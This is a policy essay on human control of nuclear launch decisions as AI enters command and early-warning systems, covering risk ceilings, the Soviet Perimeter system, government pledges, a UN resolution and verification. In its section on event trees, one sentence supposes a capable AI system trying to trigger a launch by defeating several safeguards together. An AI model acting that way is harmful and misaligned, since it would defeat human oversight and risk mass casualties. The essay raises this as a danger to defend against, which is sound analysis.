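A second person adds little protection if disagreeing is likely to end his career. Under the Department of Defense manual, each person in a two-person team must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. A protected right to refuse would also let an officer stop and ask for confirmation when an order seemed mistaken. The second officer's decision would then depend less on the first's, because he would no longer have a strong reason to go along. But the right would also stop some valid orders. If each of two officers wrongly refused one valid order in 100, the pair would fail to carry out about 2% of them.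 A country with many launch crews could probably tolerate that, though its commanders might not agree. The right would be more useful to officers assessing a warning, who can see evidence of a mistake, than to a crew with only a short coded message.

### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, because it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. They think governments should instead agree on a numerical limit for the risk of accidental launch, such as one in ten million per year, whatever mixture of people, ordinary software and AI they use.

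Their model is the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features without calculating how likely each accident was. After a major study in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they increasingly used probabilities. By 1986 their benchmark was that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Such a rule lets designers choose how to meet the target, which is useful when technology changes quickly.

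Saltini and Pan would use an event tree to estimate the risk of a launch. The tree starts with something going wrong, such as an AI system reporting a threat that doesn't exist, and branches according to whether each safeguard catches the error. Multiplying the probabilities along the branch where every safeguard fails gives the risk from that starting point, and adding the risks from all the starting points gives the total.

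Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious false report occurs once in ten years. An automatic check misses it one time in 100, and it then reaches two officers who each err one time in 100. If the officers are independent, the yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, equal to the proposed ceiling. At moderate dependence the risk is 15 times higher, and at high dependence it is 50 times higher. Whether the system passes therefore depends largely on the weight given to dependence, which has no documented basis, so a government could pass by assuming that its officers were independent.

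Confirming from experience that the rate of accidental launch is below one in ten million per year, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years without one. The roughly 80 years since 1945 can rule out only rates above about 4% per year. Nuclear power regulators face a milder version of this problem, but they can inspect the reactors and collect failure data on pumps, valves and operators from many similar plants. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods are weak at assessing human and organisational factors, which are probably the largest part of the risk here.

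It would be even harder for one country to check another's figure. Inspectors would need to know how the other side's warning software, codes and procedures worked, which an attacker would also want to know. Lin (2025) argues that because international agreements restricting AI in nuclear systems are difficult to verify, countries should manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves. But this objection applies just as much to promises of human control, which outsiders can't easily verify either, as Saltini and Pan themselves point out.

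A more serious problem is that event trees treat failures as random. An intruder who wants to start a war, such as a capable AI system trying to cause a launch, would look for the branch with the weakest safeguards and try to defeat several of them together. An accident risk of one in ten million is very weak evidence about that danger.

The ceiling therefore looks unconvincing as a treaty commitment, but the calculations could still help governments improve their own systems. Comparing two designs doesn't require an exact total. If replacing two separate displays with one AI summary raises the estimated risk tenfold under most reasonable assumptions, that is a good reason to keep the separate displays, even if nobody knows the true risk of either design. The exercise would be large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear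 Weapons* counts more than 200 components in the American command system and notes that early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI. Saltini and Pan accept that countries may find they can't confidently quantify the risk, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

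Countries could also share methods without revealing their figures. Weaver describes two studies from the mid-1990s, one by Sandia and one from a NATO workshop, on whether the five recognised nuclear powers should discuss how they keep their weapons safe. Both concluded that such discussions would be beneficial and favoured informal contacts over a formal summit.

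## Will governments keep people in the launch decision?

Any estimate of launch officers' reliability assumes that governments will keep them in place. Governments chose to put people in the launch process and could remove them if they feared a surprise attack or wanted to make a threat more frightening. Most nuclear powers have promised to keep some form of human control, but the promises cover different things, most would be easy to withdraw, and other countries have no good way to check compliance.

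### Perimeter

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee a counterattack even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leaders. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If an attack came and the system could not contact the leadership, it automatically gave launch authority to a lower-level official operating it.

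More detailed accounts come mostly from retired Soviet officers and engineers. They say the leaders first had to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation, while the system checked whether military headquarters was still in contact. If there had been explosions and contact with headquarters was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the nuclear missiles.

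By these accounts, Perimeter kept a human in the loop, since nothing would launch unless the officers in the bunker acted, but it automated the transfer of authority to them. They would have had to decide without consulting anyone, knowing only that bombs seemed to have exploded and that they could not reach Moscow. These two conditions were not fully independent, because a single bomb in Moscow, set off by accident or by terrorists, might have both triggered the sensors and cut off headquarters.

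Popular descriptions often say Perimeter could fire by itself, while Soviet veterans say that designers considered a fully automatic version but never put it into service. Accounts also differ on whether the system ran all the time or only in a crisis. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Outsiders do not know how Russia has changed it since, or how much choice the officers would have.

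Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait when a warning was uncertain. This is a reasonable argument, but a country can also guarantee retaliation without automating anything. British prime ministers, for example, write letters to submarine commanders with instructions for what to do if an attack destroys the government.

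A leader might still prefer a machine if he doubted that his officers would fire, or worried about what they might do with launch authority in peacetime. AI Frontiers argued that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to share power with a machine. But they are also unwilling to share it with generals, who are more likely than a machine to stage a coup. The temptation to automate is probably greatest for a country with a small number of missiles at known sites and no submarines to hide others in.

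Schwartz and Horowitz cite articles by two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the actual decision to launch. Whether a dead hand would let a computer make that decision depends on how much of it is left to the system's operators.

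### Would an automated threat be more effective?

Perimeter was for retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz also worry about a country that automates a nuclear threat to get away with an invasion. Such threats are usually hard to believe, because carrying one out would be disastrous for the country that made it if the other side can retaliate, and because there is a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. Automation could make the threat more believable by taking away the leader's chance to back down.

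To use invented numbers, suppose a government values defending an ally at 1 and counts a nuclear attack on its own country as a loss of 100. It should stay out of the war only if it thinks helping the ally brings more than a 1% chance of a nuclear attack. It might send troops if a human leader would have to order that attack, because it puts the chance at 0.5%, but stay out if a machine would launch it automatically, because it puts the chance at 20%.

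Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the public. Participants considered a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain and other NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. When the threat relied on automation, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

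It is hard to know how much weight to give this result. Including politicians makes the experiment more relevant than a survey of the public alone, but nobody in it faced a real war, and participants were told that the threat was automated. A real leader would have to convince NATO that the machine existed and that he had no secret way to switch it off. NATO might well doubt this, since any sensible leader would want an off switch. The experiment also tested only how people respond to such a threat, not whether a leader would be willing to make one.

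Still, the finding is worrying because it gives governments a motive to weaken human control. Letting a person refuse to launch reduces the risk of a mistaken war, but it also makes a government's threats less believable.

### What governments have promised

In January 2021, an American commission on AI and national security recommended that nuclear powers affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have since made statements in favour of human control, as have India and Pakistan. It lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea.

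A promise to keep people in control could cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, the steps that carry it out, or the information behind it, and governments' main statements differ in which of these they cover.

| Commitment | Key wording | Decision | Execution | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
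| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Assumes that the president decides | Yes | Not mentioned |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
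| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, May 2026 (unofficial translation) | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |

The 2022 text is the broadest because it covers the information that leaders receive as well as what they decide. A president who receives false information from an automated system can order a mistaken launch while keeping full control of the decision. But the governments did not say which actions count as "critical". Using software to merge satellite and radar data might count, or officials might call it a technical aid and exclude it.

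The American wording has also become slightly looser. In October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 leaves out those four words. Its promise still applies "in all cases", so the change may be only stylistic. Read literally, though, the earlier promise requires a person at every critical step, while one officer reading out an AI's assessment might satisfy the later one.

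The Biden–Xi statement covers much less, but it is a joint statement by rivals. China's version adds that humans, "instead of AI", should control the decision. A Chinese policy paper from November 2025 goes further in one respect by calling for human control of "all relevant weapons systems".

Section 1638 comes closest to requiring a human physical control, because it refers to actions people take, not just to control in general. A system that launched missiles without anyone turning a key would be hard to reconcile with it. However, it states only that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring human action, and its wording would let a machine do all the work of assessing an attack.

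Russia's statement is hard to interpret. It refers to strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders, but Perimeter was designed for when those leaders might be dead. Moscow could argue that switching the system on in advance counts as oversight. In 2024, Russia also opposed using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, saying that they had no clear definition in international law.

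Lin thinks such phrases are more useful than "in the loop", because they at least raise the question of what the person is supposed to do. A leader whose only information was an AI's recommendation would still count as "in the loop".

AI already helps to process information for the American nuclear forces. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. Promises limited to the final launch decision don't cover this growing use of AI, though the testimony doesn't show that AI assesses attack warnings or that the United States has broken any promise.

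Most of these statements would also be easy to withdraw. A president can change a policy without asking Congress, and the joint statements are not treaties. The wording of international texts can change without much notice. According to Kimball, the State Department's first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the current version does not.

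### Why nuclear powers opposed a UN resolution on human control

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that Mexico had proposed it. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of the resolution, the Assembly did three main things:

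- It demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until all nuclear weapons are gone.
- It urged nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they put this into practice.
- It called for common understandings and measures to build confidence between countries.

Although the resolution is not legally binding, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

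RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, summarises the reasons some of these governments gave. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Pakistan thought the resolution left out some of the risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear powers run their systems and how much they disclose.

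The Western objection is accurate. The resolution mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament, but not that it could help officers catch a false alarm. Still, this seems a weak reason to vote against a demand so close to what the three governments promised in 2022, and China, which had a similar complaint, only abstained.

RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour, which seems a better explanation. A government can decide what its own promise means and when it no longer applies, but it has less freedom once other countries have agreed on a standard and can ask for evidence. The votes are therefore poor evidence that any of these governments plans to automate a launch, but they suggest that the governments don't want outsiders judging how they keep their promises.

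On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, and neither Britain nor France voted against it or abstained. The United States voted against it, although it had supported a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared a global system of "centralized control over a critical technology". American opposition to resolution 80/23 was therefore probably also part of a wider resistance to international rules on AI.

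The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the session that opened in September 2026, which ensured that the Assembly could return to the issue but didn't commit anyone to a second resolution. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports a separate appeal, made at a UN conference on 4 December 2026 by the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the appeal is more a sign of concern among other countries than of any change in nuclear policy.

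### The bill in Congress

An American law would be harder to undo than a presidential statement, because Congress would have to vote to change it. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act with stronger wording than section 1638. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's Republican majority accepted this version even though it came largely from a Democratic bill, which suggests fairly broad support for the idea.

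The ban would stop a machine from making the final decision, but its quoted wording doesn't clearly cover the information used to make that decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would also ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting. The committee did not include her proposal.

Software that suggests targets during a crisis could steer a president towards an attack when nobody has time to check its reasoning. Lin considers AI less risky when planners choose targets in advance, because people have time to review its suggestions. Banning AI targeting in both cases would be easier to enforce than a rule that depends on timing, but it would also rule out some uses that might help planners find mistakes or design less destructive options.

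The Senate text would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI, which could be useful even without a ban. If the database covered nuclear warning systems, officials could use it to estimate how often AI makes errors and how often people catch them. The draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so it is not a general attempt to slow automation.

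None of this was law by the end of November 2026. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee had approved its own version of the defence act in early June. Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) said on 28 November that Congress was still negotiating the final version. Negotiators can drop or weaken a provision at this stage, so the ban may not survive even though one Senate committee approved it.

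### Can one country check another?

Arms control has usually dealt with objects that can be counted. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, and observe missile tests. Lin argues that limits on AI are different because the work happens indoors and depends on software. Inspectors would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a government could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

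Checking that a launch still requires a person would mean inspecting software as well as the launch crew. Inspectors could visit a launch centre and watch two officers turn their keys in a demonstration, but this would show only that people can launch the missiles. To rule out a launch by computer, inspectors would have to trace every cable and program that can send a launch signal. No nuclear power is likely to reveal that much to a rival.

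Checking a few sites would not reveal much either. Suppose a country has 50 launch centres and has secretly automated one of them. Inspectors who choose five at random have a 10% chance of picking it. If the country has automated ten, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 69%, assuming that the inspectors would recognise the change. But if the automation is in a central computer that can send orders to all the missiles, inspectors could visit every launch centre without finding it.

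An inspection would also go out of date quickly. A government could install new software soon after the inspectors left, or keep an automatic system switched off until a crisis.

Physical gaps are slightly more promising. If a launch circuit has a break that only a person can close, an engineer can examine the break without reading any code. The country being inspected would still have to reveal some of its wiring, and the engineer could not be sure there was no second circuit. The method might suit allies, or countries that already trust each other enough to exchange technical information. It seems much less realistic for the United States and Russia, whose last treaty limiting the size of their arsenals expired in 2026.

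Promises of human control still have some value despite Lin's conclusion. A country that secretly lets a computer launch its missiles takes on a large risk of destroying itself by mistake, whereas secretly building extra missiles may give it an advantage over its rivals. Governments therefore have a good reason to keep people in the launch decision even if nobody is checking. That reason would be weaker for a government that expected to lose its leaders in a first strike, or that thought an automated threat would help it win a war, and such a government would also have the most reason to lie about human control.

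### Turning a promise into a procedure

The Arms Control Association said in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were holding no active discussions on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. Kimball, who directs the Association, suggests several measures:

- Governments should physically disconnect AI that helps with early warning from the authority to launch.
- Command systems should have automatic barriers that block nuclear use unless a person approves it.
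- Governments should not use AI to select nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war.
- Nuclear powers should stop planning for rapid retaliation.
- They should report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.

A physical disconnection would work like an interlock, so it wouldn't protect a president from false information. But a government could build one without waiting for a treaty. The automatic barriers would be most reliable if they were hardware too.

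Giving up plans for rapid retaliation would probably do more to keep people in the decision, because it would remove much of the pressure to automate. A government that can retaliate days later has little need for software that saves four minutes. Lin also argues that the risk of AI depends heavily on a country's nuclear forces. But commanders would worry about losing missiles in their silos, and countries without submarines that can survive an attack would find it hardest to wait.

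Lin also offers tests for the limits that countries set on their own use of AI. He considers a use less risky if mistakes have small consequences, if people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts, and if the rest of the system still works without the AI. Software used to predict when a missile part will fail does well on these tests, but software used to judge whether an enemy intends to attack does badly because its users have little time and no sure way to check the answer. Lin thinks AI could even strengthen some human controls, for example by helping to confirm the identity of people who enter a weapons site.

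Regular reports would depend on governments telling the truth, and resolution 80/23 already lets them withhold details on national security grounds. The reports could still be useful if the promises in them were specific. A general promise to keep a human in the loop is compatible with almost any system, so it would be hard to catch a government breaking it. A government could instead promise that two officers would see unprocessed data from two kinds of sensor before any attack warning reached the president. Its own auditors and legislators could check this without showing a rival how the system worked. Foreign governments could not confirm it directly, but they might one day learn from a budget document, a former officer or an intelligence report that it was false.
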